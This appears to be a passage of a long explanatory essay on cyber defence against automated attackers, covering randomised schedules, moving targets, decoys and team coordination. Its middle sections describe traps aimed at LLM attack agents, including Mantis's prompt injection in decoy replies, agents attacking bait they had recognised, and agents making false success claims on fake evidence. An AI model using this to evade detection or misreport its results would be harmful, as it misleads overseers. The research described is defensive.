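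A model may also stop randomising when its opponent seems weak. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Lingyu Yang (2025) found that strong models could be prompted to play more randomly, but gave this up against weaker opponents and exploited their patterns. This makes sense if the opponent really is weak, since an analyst should guard A every night if the attacker always hits it. But a clever attacker could hit A for a week to encourage this, and then move to B.

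People therefore seem to have little or no advantage over language models in randomising, and both do worse than a one-line program that draws a random number. A person can match the program by tossing two coins each night and guarding B only if both land heads. An intruder on the network also can't read the coins. If a computer draws next week's schedule and stores it where the attacker can find it, the company again loses 1.5 a night.

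### Letting a computer draw the schedule

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a computer in this way since 2007. They didn't have enough officers to stop cars on every road into the airport all the time, and an attacker could watch where the checkpoints were before choosing a road. Before 2007, they alternated, opening a checkpoint one day and closing it the next. In the two-server game, a defender who alternates loses 2 a night, more than with any other schedule in the table above.

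Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008), describe the system they built to replace this. ARMOR first builds a version of the game for each period of the day. Its values depend on how much damage an attack by each road could do, how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker given the traffic, and what kinds of attacker the police expect. The program then finds the best mixed strategy, assuming attackers will observe it before they act. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. ARMOR then draws a schedule at random, using the probabilities in that strategy.

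If there are two checkpoints for three roads, and the third road matters much less than the others, the program might choose the first two roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. The real problems were larger, and the program had to consider as many as 784 ways of assigning several dog units to patrol the seven terminals.

In simulations, three dog units on ARMOR's weighted schedule scored better than six sent to terminals at random with equal probability. This is partly because Pita and colleagues scored both schedules by the values ARMOR was designed to optimise. But the result also fits the two-server game, in which the coin toss loses twice as much as the weighted schedule.

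It is harder to say whether ARMOR made the airport safer. Police made several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. Other agencies adopted similar systems anyway. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues describe one that schedules air marshals on international flights and another that schedules patrols in the port of Boston. The U.S. Coast Guard, which runs the port patrols, says it adopted its system because human scheduling "leads to predictable patterns".

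These systems still need people to estimate what each target is worth, and a wrong estimate can greatly increase losses. If an attack on server A causes a loss of 9 but the analyst estimates it at 3, the analyst will leave A open a quarter of the time and lose 2.25 a night on average, when the right schedule would lose 0.9.

ARMOR also lets officers force or forbid a checkpoint, because they may have intelligence that the program lacks about a particular road. But each override makes the schedule less random, and frequent overrides would bring back the patterns the system was meant to remove. The program therefore warns officers when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but leaves the decision to them.

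A SOC could use the same idea for alerts. If its analysts never open alerts below a certain severity, an intruder who knows this can stay below the line. Suppose they also open a random 2% of the minor alerts. An intruder who causes 20 of them then has a 33% chance that somebody will look at at least one. In the earlier example of a company with about 10,000 alerts a day, this would take around 200 investigations, more than half of what the eight analysts can handle, so the company would have to decide whether the extra detection was worth it. (A group that shares out its work at random also has to coordinate, or several analysts may end up guarding the same server.)

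### Defences that move

Defenders can also vary the systems themselves. In moving target defence, they repeatedly change something an attacker relies on, such as a server's network address or the software it runs. Many operating systems do this on a small scale by loading programs into different parts of memory each time they start, so an attacker can't know in advance where to find a piece of code.

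Moving a server makes it somewhat harder to find, but having more possible addresses helps much more. Suppose a server is at one of 1,000 addresses. If it stays still, an attacker who tries them one by one needs about 500 tries on average. If it jumps to a new random address after every try, the attacker needs 1,000 on average, which takes about ten seconds at 100 tries a second. With a billion addresses, an attacker working at the same rate would need about 58 days on average to find a server that never moved.

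Moving helps mainly by making the attacker's information go out of date. Suppose an attacker needs two hours to break into a server after finding it, and has to start again if the address changes in the meantime. If the address changes every eight hours, the attacker finishes in time 75% of the time. Changing it every hour would stop this attacker. But an automated attacker that needs only ten minutes would succeed 98% of the time against the eight-hour schedule and 83% of the time against the hourly one. The defender could change the address even more often, but each change risks cutting off people using the server.

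Legitimate users also need to find the server, so some directory must hold its current address. An intruder who has taken over an employee's computer can look up the address there like anyone else. Moving addresses therefore protects better against attackers outside the network than against those already inside.

Changing the software has a different weakness. If a company switches at random between two web server programs, an attack that works on only one of them fails half the time. An attacker who tries on four different nights still has a 94% chance of getting in, unless a failed attempt reveals the attack. The company also has to keep two programs free of faults instead of one.

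### Surprise without randomness

People may have more of an advantage in improvisation, which is unpredictable in a different way. A random schedule hides which of the known options the defender has chosen, while an improvised move can surprise the attacker because it wasn't one of those options. The attacker will fail to predict a move that nobody has made before, even if the defender chose it for a logical reason rather than at random.

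Suppose that one night the analyst leaves both servers unguarded and watches a network connection that intruders normally use to reach either of them. An attacker who expected this could take another route, but one who has only ever seen the analyst guard A or B won't think to, so the company loses nothing that night. If the analyst does this one night in ten and always surprises the attacker, the average loss falls from 0.75 to 0.675. If the attacker learns to recognise those nights, takes the other route and hits A, the average rises to 0.975, which is worse than if the analyst had always guarded a server.

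A random number generator can select only from the list it is given, so it could not have produced the idea of watching the connection. Humans contribute here by adding to the list, which is a form of creativity. This differs from planting false information for the attacker to find, as with a decoy, because the analyst only needs to do something the attacker hasn't anticipated.

The evidence for this advantage is indirect. The laboratory and sports studies measured how people choose between fixed options, so they don't show how well people invent new ones under pressure. The human wins against very strong Go programs show that a strong machine can have blind spots. But an unfamiliar move can also be a bad one, and an analyst improvising during an attack has little time to check.

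Any advantage will shrink as attackers collect more data. Palacios-Huerta notes that professional footballers keep written records of their opponents' penalties. Companies that publish detailed accounts of how they handled an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, help other defenders but also show future attackers and the models they use what defenders do. If attackers share what they learn, one of them seeing a trick once could be enough for all of them to learn it.

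Better reasoning would also reduce the attacker's need for data. An attacker that experiments on the defenders, as the models in Zero Energy did on the network, can send a harmless probe and watch how they respond before committing to an attack. However, an alert defender could notice the probe.

Defenders could also lose this advantage by becoming more alike. Foster warns that an opponent's experience against one copy of a model could help it exploit other copies with similar instructions, though nobody has yet shown opponents learning to do this. The attacker in the two-server game needed about 44 nights to discover one analyst's habit of never guarding B two nights in a row. If 44 companies left the choice to identical copies of a model with that habit, an attacker who could watch them all would have the same evidence after two nights. Human analysts who all ask one model what to try next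 could become predictable in the same way.

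## Decoys and traps for automated attackers

Attackers learn about a defender from what they see on the network, and the defender controls much of what they see. A company can add a server that does nothing, leave a false password in a file or send a visitor to a copy of its website. The company knows which of these are fake, but an intruder has to find out. Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade (2017), in *Friend or Faux*, argued that deception could help rebalance a contest that favours attackers, because it affects an intruder's decisions as well as their access, leading them to waste effort and reveal their presence.

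Deception can also take away the clear measure of success that automated attackers rely on. An attacker that logs in to a fake server and copies a fake database may report success and stop.

This advantage comes from owning the network, so a defender has it whether people or machines run the defence. People have an advantage over machines here only if they make or run decoys better.

### Why decoy alerts are usually real

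A decoy is a fake system, file or credential placed to mislead or expose an intruder. Security staff often call a fake machine a honeypot and a fake password or key a honeytoken. Nobody needs a decoy to do their job, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder.

This avoids most of the base-rate problem. In the earlier example of a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, fewer than 1% of alerts were real. Suppose a set of decoys catches only 10 of the 100, and harmless activity, such as an inventory program that contacts every machine, sets off two alerts a day. Then 10 of the 12 daily alerts, or 83%, are real. The decoys miss 90% of malicious events, but catching one event from each intrusion can be enough.

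A decoy works only if the intruder comes across it. On a network with 50 real machines and 5 decoys, an intruder who tries ten machines at random has about a 65% chance of touching at least one decoy. With 50 decoys, the chance is 97% after five machines. An intruder who already knows where the database is may touch none.

### Professional testers among fake machines

The Tularosa study tested decoys on human attackers. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results of 123 professional testers, who each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network. Every copy had 50 real machines. For about half the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. They also told about half the testers that the network might contain deception,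 whether or not it did.

| Decoys on the network | Warned of possible deception | Testers | Average successful exploits reported | Average EternalBlue alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had left several machines open to it. The last column counts the alerts that a detection tool raised about attempts to use it on real machines. On both measures, testers did significantly worse when there were decoys. (The paper also gives a combined average of 1.4 reported successes for the two decoy groups, which is lower than either group's own figure, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain.)

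The decoys were even better at detection. Every tester who faced them touched one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Testers first touched a decoy after an average of 21 minutes without a warning and 12 minutes with one. If an automated attacker in the fastest Zero Energy run touched a decoy after 21 minutes, the defender would have nearly five hours left, compared with 78 minutes if detection took four hours.

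The testers could hardly tell the decoys from real machines. Of the commands they typed that contained a machine's address, 52% named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so choosing at random would have given about the same result. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

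Warning testers about deception seems to have helped the defence, although defenders usually try to keep decoys secret. Some of the warned testers went looking for the deception, which is probably why they touched decoys sooner. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), testers who believed there was deception were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. Warning testers when there were no decoys had no statistically significant effect, although one tester in that group complained that the network "was filled with deception".

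Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures and left out most differences that were not significant, so some of the reported effects may be due to chance. The result was weaker on the measure closest to real harm. Thirteen testers copied valuable files when the network had no decoys, compared with six when it did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The testers also had only a day, while more than half said their usual jobs took a week or longer, and they risked nothing by being careless. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, provides some limited support, finding that deception on individual machines prevented people from completing a data theft.

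### Traps written for language models

When an attack failed on a decoy, the testers who had not been warned tended to blame their tools or themselves and try again. Language models have different weaknesses, and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) lists several found in the models of the time. Those models relied on whatever text they read during an attack, chose faults that looked like textbook examples over others, lost track of earlier details, and followed one lead until it was exhausted.

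Ayzenshteyn and colleagues developed 15 techniques that exploit these weaknesses. Some make a valuable file look unimportant, while others lead the attacker into an endless loop or persuade it to give up. One kind of fake password contains unusual characters that people and language models copy differently, so the defender can tell whether a person or a model read it. The techniques protected all 11 capture-the-flag machines in the tests. But the researchers assumed that nobody would help the attacking system when it got stuck.

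An earlier system, Mantis, relied on prompt injection, hiding instructions in text so that a language model follows them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes how Mantis automatically sets up decoys and puts such instructions in their replies. Mantis can mislead the attacker or get it to compromise its own machine. Many defenders couldn't use the second option because it amounts to hacking back.

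Traps of both kinds seem to have stopped working on newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted 13 traps at once in each of 15 vulnerable web applications and gave each of four models three attempts at every application. Each model succeeded at least once on the same number of applications with the traps as without them: 13 of 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, 11 for GLM-5.3, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 2 for MiniMax M3.

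The models' records suggest why. They ignored six of the traps because these were irrelevant to what they were trying at the time, and dropped five more after one or two checks. The last two failed because the models already had better evidence of a real way in. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival system and built their own versions of the traps, so the original developers might have got better results. Still, poor construction alone doesn't easily explain why the traps had no effect on any of the four models.

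### Seeing a trap and touching it anyway

AI models sometimes attack a trap even after recognising it. The security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models lists of things an attacker might find, such as files and web requests, and asked which they would attack. Some items were real weaknesses and others were bait. According to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, the models chose the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers who had answered similar questions earlier. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

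This was a questionnaire, so attacking bait had no consequences. The models also picked out 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the people, which suggests that the models were more willing to attack in general. People were slightly less likely to attack bait than a real weakness, while the models were almost equally likely to attack either.

Whether an attacker touches a decoy out of confusion or indifference matters if the defender wants to distract the attacker, but not if the goal is detection. In the same study, bait reduced people's attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no clear effect on the models, which attacked both the bait and the real weakness.

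Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated detection from prevention in a small live test. The target was a mock service with a page that leaked a real key. In two exploratory runs, a model took the key, stole the records and never touched the decoys placed elsewhere. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model under three conditions:

| The page that leaked the key | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
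| --- | --- | --- |
| Still leaks it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from removing the leak. The fake key added only detection, but it worked very well because it was placed where the attacker had to look. In a separate test on a cloud server, the defence refused an attacker's request within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker starting to log in to a decoy. For a defender willing to automate that response, the time needed to decide and act is hardly a concern.

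However, Ghifiardi also found a new source of false alarms. In one run, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it came across, and lost its access. If a company's own AI agents caused 50 such alerts a day in the million-event example, the share of decoy alerts that were real would fall from 83% to 16%. The company would need to keep its agents away from the decoys, or make sure that cutting one off by mistake did little harm.

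Attackers can also learn to look for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Rouxii, an attacking agent, identified freely available honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the usual clues, and 19% of the time when they didn't. These honeypots are therefore risky to use against a prepared attacker.

### Decoys that respond

A fixed decoy contains nothing new for an attacker who has already checked it. Wang and colleagues' AgentSnare system creates more of the fake environment as the attacker explores. If the attacker opens a configuration file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one, perhaps with a database address and a password. An ordinary program records these details, so that the file reads the same an hour later and the password works where it should. The attacker can compare the details without finding a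 contradiction.

Wang and colleagues compared it with two other fake machines on the same 60 combinations:

| Defence | Combinations with a successful attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed traps | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, which gives scripted replies | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, which gives replies written by a language model | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The attackers spent half of their actions inside AgentSnare's decoy. Of their 724 valid claims to have completed the task, 648 rested on fake evidence. Rouxii, the agent that checks for signs of a decoy as it works, was more careful about what it claimed but broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three with no defence.

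A person could hardly match AgentSnare, which answered a typical command in about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers at once, and had to keep each answer consistent with all its earlier answers to the same attacker.

AgentSnare leaves the real application exposed, so it protects only while the attacker chooses the decoy or treats its task as complete. The attackers in these tests had 200 actions per attempt, and one allowed more might explore the decoy and then return to the real target. Another responsive system was much less effective in a similar arrangement. *AgentTrap* (2026) reports that the system reduced the success rate of eight attacking agents from 95.8% to 79.2%.

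*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap that attackers don't choose to enter. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's code, lists the places an attacker is most likely to try, and plans fake pages and passwords. A fixed program then watches each visitor. If a visitor touches a decoy or sends attack code to one of the listed places, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so the attack can succeed only against the copy.

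This cut successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 applications to 5. Roh and colleagues also tested ARTEX, a framework that connects AI models to attack tools. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within two months of its release in July 2026. Its successes fell from 20 of 40 applications to none, although nine of the 40 defended applications had no valid run. On 20 new applications, its successes fell from 15 to none. ARTEX's attacks often worked on the copy instead, in 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones.

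ARTEX was the easier of the two attackers to fool. It reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those it also labelled something else a decoy in the same report. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the defence still stopped most of its attacks. Once the program has identified an attacker, it can redirect the attacker whether or not the fakes are convincing.

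Ordinary detection may account for much of this defence's success. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs against it, the attacker was detected because it sent attack code to a listed place, and in the other 23 because it touched a decoy or another fake page. Roh and colleagues didn't test a defence that simply blocked visitors once it had identified them, so nobody knows how much the copy added. The test also treated all of the attacker's traffic as coming from one visitor, but a real attacker could appear to be a new visitor each time it changed address.

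### A blind spot in Go

Newer models ignore traps that worked a year earlier, but even very strong programs can still have blind spots. The board game Go is a clean test of this because neither side can hide anything or change the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo and let it consult KataGo's network while it learned.

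The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it wasn't good at Go in the usual sense. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo detected the danger too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

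A person could therefore exploit the blind spot, but a machine had found it. The blind spot was also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: training on positions that show the trick, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some repairs stopped the known attack, but none stopped attackers newly trained against the repaired program, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. These 2024 results don't establish whether the latest Go programs still have the weakness.

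Finding a similar weakness in an automated attacker would take a lot of practice against it. The Go researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, but a defender may not know which model to practise against. Pasquini and colleagues have developed a way to find out. In one of their decoys, the attacker must fill in a form describing what it is doing before it can collect fake keys. Models write these descriptions differently, and some give their own name when prompted. The method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told models to give a false name, the models' writing still helped to identify them.

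If anybody can download the attacker's model, the defender could test decoys on it in advance, and a machine could do most of the testing. Wang and colleagues trained AgentSnare in roughly this way. They let a simulated attacker react to several decoys, kept whichever one engaged it most, and trained the small model on 24,807 of these choices.

### What people add to a decoy

Machines now seem better than people at producing decoys in bulk, keeping them consistent and responding to an attacker within a fraction of a second. They can also design decoys for a particular application. Planning the defence that Roh and colleagues tested typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. For the first set of applications, the planning model identified the vulnerable part of the code in only 22 of 39 plans. In the valid runs where it had missed a fault that ARTEX could otherwise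 exploit, the defence still identified the attacker another way.

The case for using people is strongest when a decoy needs a plausible story about a particular organisation. Suppose a manufacturer is rumoured to be buying a competitor. A folder of fake documents about the purchase would interest a spy, but the documents would have to use the right code name, mention the right lawyers and sit on a server where the finance director would put them. These details aren't in the application's code. Someone who works there would also notice if the supposed author had already left the company.

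In *HoneyContent*, Pappa and Roberts argue that such storylines could make decoys seem more real to both people and AI attackers, but theirs is a position paper, not an experiment. Developers are also trying to automate this part. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes a system that builds information about an organisation into its fake credentials. As with local knowledge about alerts, a machine can use whatever the staff write down, so the human advantage is probably knowing things nobody has recorded.

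No study in this section tested human-designed and machine-designed decoys for the same organisation against the same attackers, so the value of A for this job is unknown. It could also change if many companies let the same model write their decoys, because an attacker who had seen enough of them might learn to recognise the style. Seeing other companies' decoys would be less help in spotting a strange but believable detail from somebody in the finance department.

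People also need to decide where the decoys go and what happens to someone who touches one. The program Roh and colleagues tested never moves a visitor back from the copy to the real application. If it misclassified a customer as an attacker, the customer could place an order, see a confirmation and wait for a delivery that the company knew nothing about.

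## Randomising together as a group

A single analyst can make an unpredictable choice by tossing a coin in private, but many responses take more than one person. To remove an intruder from a server, the network team may have to cut the server's connections while the identity team cancels stolen passwords and the server team stops the intruder's programs. If one team works on the wrong server, the intruder keeps a way out. So the defenders must all make the same choice without letting the intruder predict it.

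### Searching two servers

Suppose an intruder is on server A or server B, and n defenders each choose one server to search. The defenders succeed only if they all search the server the intruder is on. The intruder knows the method they use to choose, but not the result of any coin flip.

If each defender tosses a separate coin, each picks the right server half the time, so all n pick it with probability (1/2)ⁿ. For three defenders, that is 12.5%.

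No other way of choosing separately can guarantee a higher chance of catching the intruder. Let pᵢ be the probability that defender i searches A. The group catches an intruder on A with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and an intruder on B with probability (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). The product of these two probabilities has n factors of the form pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), each at most 1/4, so it is at most (1/4)ⁿ. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore at most (1/2)ⁿ, and the intruder will choose the server where the group has that smaller chance of catching them.

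Now suppose the defenders all see the same coin and the intruder doesn't. If they all search A on heads and B on tails, they succeed half the time, however many of them there are. They can't guarantee more than this. The chance that they all search A and the chance that they all search B add up to at most 1, so at least one is 1/2 or less, and the intruder can choose that server.

The shared coin is therefore better by a factor of (1/2) ÷ (1/2)ⁿ, or 2ⁿ⁻¹:

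| Defenders | Separate coins | Shared coin | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 16 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 512 |

The coin is an example of shared randomness, a secret random value that every member of a group knows. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) solved the same game for m servers, where the ratio is mⁿ⁻¹. They also proved that the ratio can't be larger in any other game with the same number of players and options, so the search is an extreme case. In games with randomly generated payoffs, shared randomness improved two teammates' results by only about 15% on average when they had many options.

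The gain also depends on how many defenders the job needs. If one searcher is enough, two defenders should take a server each. They will always find the intruder, even one who has read the plan, whereas with separate coins they would both search the wrong server a quarter of the time. If the job needs two searchers, three defenders flipping separate coins succeed 50% of the time, as often as they would with a shared coin. A manager who can't arrange shared randomness may therefore be able to add a defender instead.

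### What the theory assumes about communication

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the standard theory for teams that can't share a coin. The teammates have the same goal and face one adversary. They can agree on probabilities in advance, but each must then randomise separately. The team-maxmin equilibrium is the set of probabilities that gives the team its best guaranteed result, which in the search game means each defender flips a fair coin.

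In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that, among equilibria without correlated choices, none is better for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium. Others can be much worse. For example, if all three defenders always search A and the intruder is always on B, the defenders never succeed, but a single defender switching to B doesn't help, so the team can get stuck with a bad strategy even when every member knows it is bad.

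*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extends the theory to games with several steps and compares three levels of communication. Suppose a monitoring analyst can see which server the intruder is on but can't act, while two engineers can act but can't see the intruder. Both engineers have to choose the right server.

| When the team can communicate | Chance of success | How hard the best plan is to compute in general |
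| --- | --- | --- |
| Never (team-maxmin equilibrium) | 25% | NP-hard, and hard even to approximate closely |
| Only before the attack (the correlated version) | 50% | NP-hard if the game has several steps |
| Before and during the attack | 100% | Fast |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Full communication makes planning easier because the team then acts like one player, and fast methods exist for games between two players. The correlated version is also easy to compute if the team is small and everybody makes one choice at the same time. Ten defenders who each choose between two servers have 1,024 possible combinations, but 30 have over a billion.

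Some defenders can't communicate. Celli and Gatti give the example of separate security agencies that protect the same place but whose organisational rules stop them from sharing information. When defenders can communicate, the monitoring analyst's message helps them more than any shared coin flip, as long as the intruder can't read it.

More recent work makes some of these plans faster to compute. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a team as a single player who repeatedly forgets things, because one teammate may not know what another knows. It then builds an equivalent game for a player who forgets nothing. The computation required grows roughly with (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where b is the largest number of options at any choice and k measures how much the teammates' information differs. With two options, this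 factor is 9 when k is 1 and 729 when k is 5, so it is much easier to plan for teammates who see the same logs.

Attackers can form teams too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had earlier left each other messages on OpenAI's network. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding an equilibrium between two teams of two is as hard as finding one in games with no team structure, for which researchers know no fast general method. These results concern the worst case, but a SOC choosing between three sensible plans could work out the probabilities on paper.

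### Giving everyone the same secret

A team can prepare its coin tosses in advance. Choosing between two servers each night for 30 nights takes 30 tosses, which fit on a card. For longer periods, each defender can run the same program with the same seed, a short secret number that the program expands into a long sequence that looks random. Their choices then match each night without their sending messages.

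The defenders can even agree on the seed while the intruder watches. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013), the players can communicate only through their visible moves. One player publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages that only that player can decrypt. Another player encrypts a random seed with it and sends the result. An opponent who can't break the encryption learns nothing useful, so the team can use the seed to coordinate its later moves.

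The channel can therefore be public as long as the seed stays secret. An intruder who takes over one defender's laptop and finds the seed can calculate every future toss. A second version of Halpern and colleagues' method limits how long the players use any one key, and a security team could replace its seeds regularly for a similar reason.

Teammates may also be able to use their own past actions as a shared source of randomness. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) analyses repeated games in which teammates know each other's moves exactly but the opponent gets only imperfect signals of them. For example, two analysts could choose tonight's server by whether they closed an odd or even number of alerts last night, if the intruder can't see the total.

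A little secure communication gives part of the benefit. If two defenders can share a coin flip on only half of the nights, they succeed 50% of the time on those nights and 25% on the others, or 37.5% overall. *Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables* (Cuff, 2008) works out the smallest amount of secure communication that a two-player team needs to reach a given result.

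People have a small advantage in keeping the seed secret, because an intruder on the network can't read a card in somebody's drawer. AI defenders have to store the seed on a computer, ideally one that the intruder can't reach.

### Playbooks and intruders who read them

Most security teams coordinate with a playbook, a written procedure for responding to an attack, instead of a coin flip. If the playbook tells everyone to search server A, the defenders succeed half the time against an intruder who hasn't read it and is equally likely to be on either server. An intruder who has read it will be on the other server, so the defenders will never succeed.

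Let s be the chance that the intruder knows the playbook. The defenders then succeed with probability (1 − s)/2, which is better than tossing separate coins if

s < 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

Following a shared playbook beats choosing separately as long as the chance that it has leaked is below 50% for two defenders, 75% for three and 94% for five. A large team is therefore better off with a playbook that has probably leaked than with letting each member choose separately. It would do better still with a playbook that describes both searches and has the team choose between them with a shared, secret coin flip. The team would then succeed half the time even if the intruder had read the playbook.

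This stops working if the intruder can read the result of the toss. The criminal group Scattered Spider often searches a victim's Slack, Teams and email for discussions of the intrusion and the response, according to a warning in FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider*, quoted in Anvilogic's *CISA, FBI, and Allies Release July 2025 Update on Scattered Spider’s Attack* (2025). Its members have sometimes joined the response calls.

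If three defenders announce a shared coin toss in a channel the intruder is reading, they will never succeed, whereas they would succeed 12.5% of the time if each tossed their own coin. The formula for a leaked playbook applies here too, so they should give up the shared coin only if they think the intruder is more than 75% likely to know the result. Moving the conversation to a safer channel would be better, but a phone call is safer only if somebody checks who is on it.

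The Scattered Spider warning is good evidence that intruders read live discussions. There is less evidence that they study written playbooks, although they could easily do so if a company kept its playbooks on the same systems. An intruder could also learn a procedure from the harmless probes described earlier.

### When to depart from the procedure

A defender who knows something the others don't may want to ignore the common plan. In the search game, ignoring the plan can make things worse even if the defender is probably right.

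Suppose three defenders use a shared coin flip to choose between two servers, and one of them finds a clue that points to the right server 80% of the time. If that defender follows the clue while the other two follow the coin, all three are on the right server only 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), compared with 50% if they all follow the coin. If the defender shares the clue and they all follow it, they succeed 80% of the time. In this case the procedure should encourage defenders to report clues rather than act on them alone. The team also has to consider who could have left the clue, because an intruder who can plant one can send everyone to the wrong server.

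Small departures also add up in a large group. If each of ten defenders independently ignores the plan one night in ten, their chance of success falls from 50% to about 17%.

Letting individual defenders decide for themselves is much safer for actions that work without others taking part, such as isolating one laptop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an "action envelope" for AI defenders, in which an accountable person decides in advance which reversible actions the machine may take without asking. A company could give its human analysts a similar list and require a common plan for actions that fail unless everyone takes part.

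### Copies that share a weakness

AI defenders are much easier to coordinate than people. A hundred copies of a model can run the same random number program with the same seed and all search the same server, without communicating. But the copies may also share a weakness, so text that persuades one copy to ignore an intruder may persuade the other 99.

Security researchers call a group of identical systems a monoculture, after the farming term for planting a single crop. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture. At the time, Windows accounted for over 90% of consumer systems. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same faults. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns,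 but not against an attack that works on all of them. Geer and colleagues concluded that society needed more than one kind of system.

Ghanem makes a similar argument about the AI models that write, defend and test software. The chance that two systems both fail on a task is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two tend to find the same cases difficult. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to detect, and two models each miss half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each model misses 10% of attacks overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. In fact both miss 5%, even if chance alone decides which of the hard attacks each one misses. Two identical copies that always fail together would miss 10%.

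Ghanem cites two 2026 experiments that found this problem in AI-written code. In the first, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents using 23 models write 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Combining three versions by majority vote still cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the second, Nogueira and colleagues combined the work of five models and got less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given.

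These experiments tested programming rather than defence, and Ghanem says nobody has yet measured whether models fail together across writing, defending and testing. People share blind spots too. In a much earlier experiment that Ghanem also cites, 27 programs written separately by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

### The case for using one system

The main reply to Geer and colleagues is that diversity is expensive and can slow repairs. In *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to reduce the cost of buying and maintaining them, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design fault grounds one.

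Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, took this reply seriously even though he had co-written the 2003 report. He argued that one system secured by experts is safer than two set up by less skilled staff, and that two kinds of system are little better than one. He also noted that a monoculture is less uniform than it looks. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same software had different protections around them. Software fixes and antivirus updates that spread quickly also limit such attacks.

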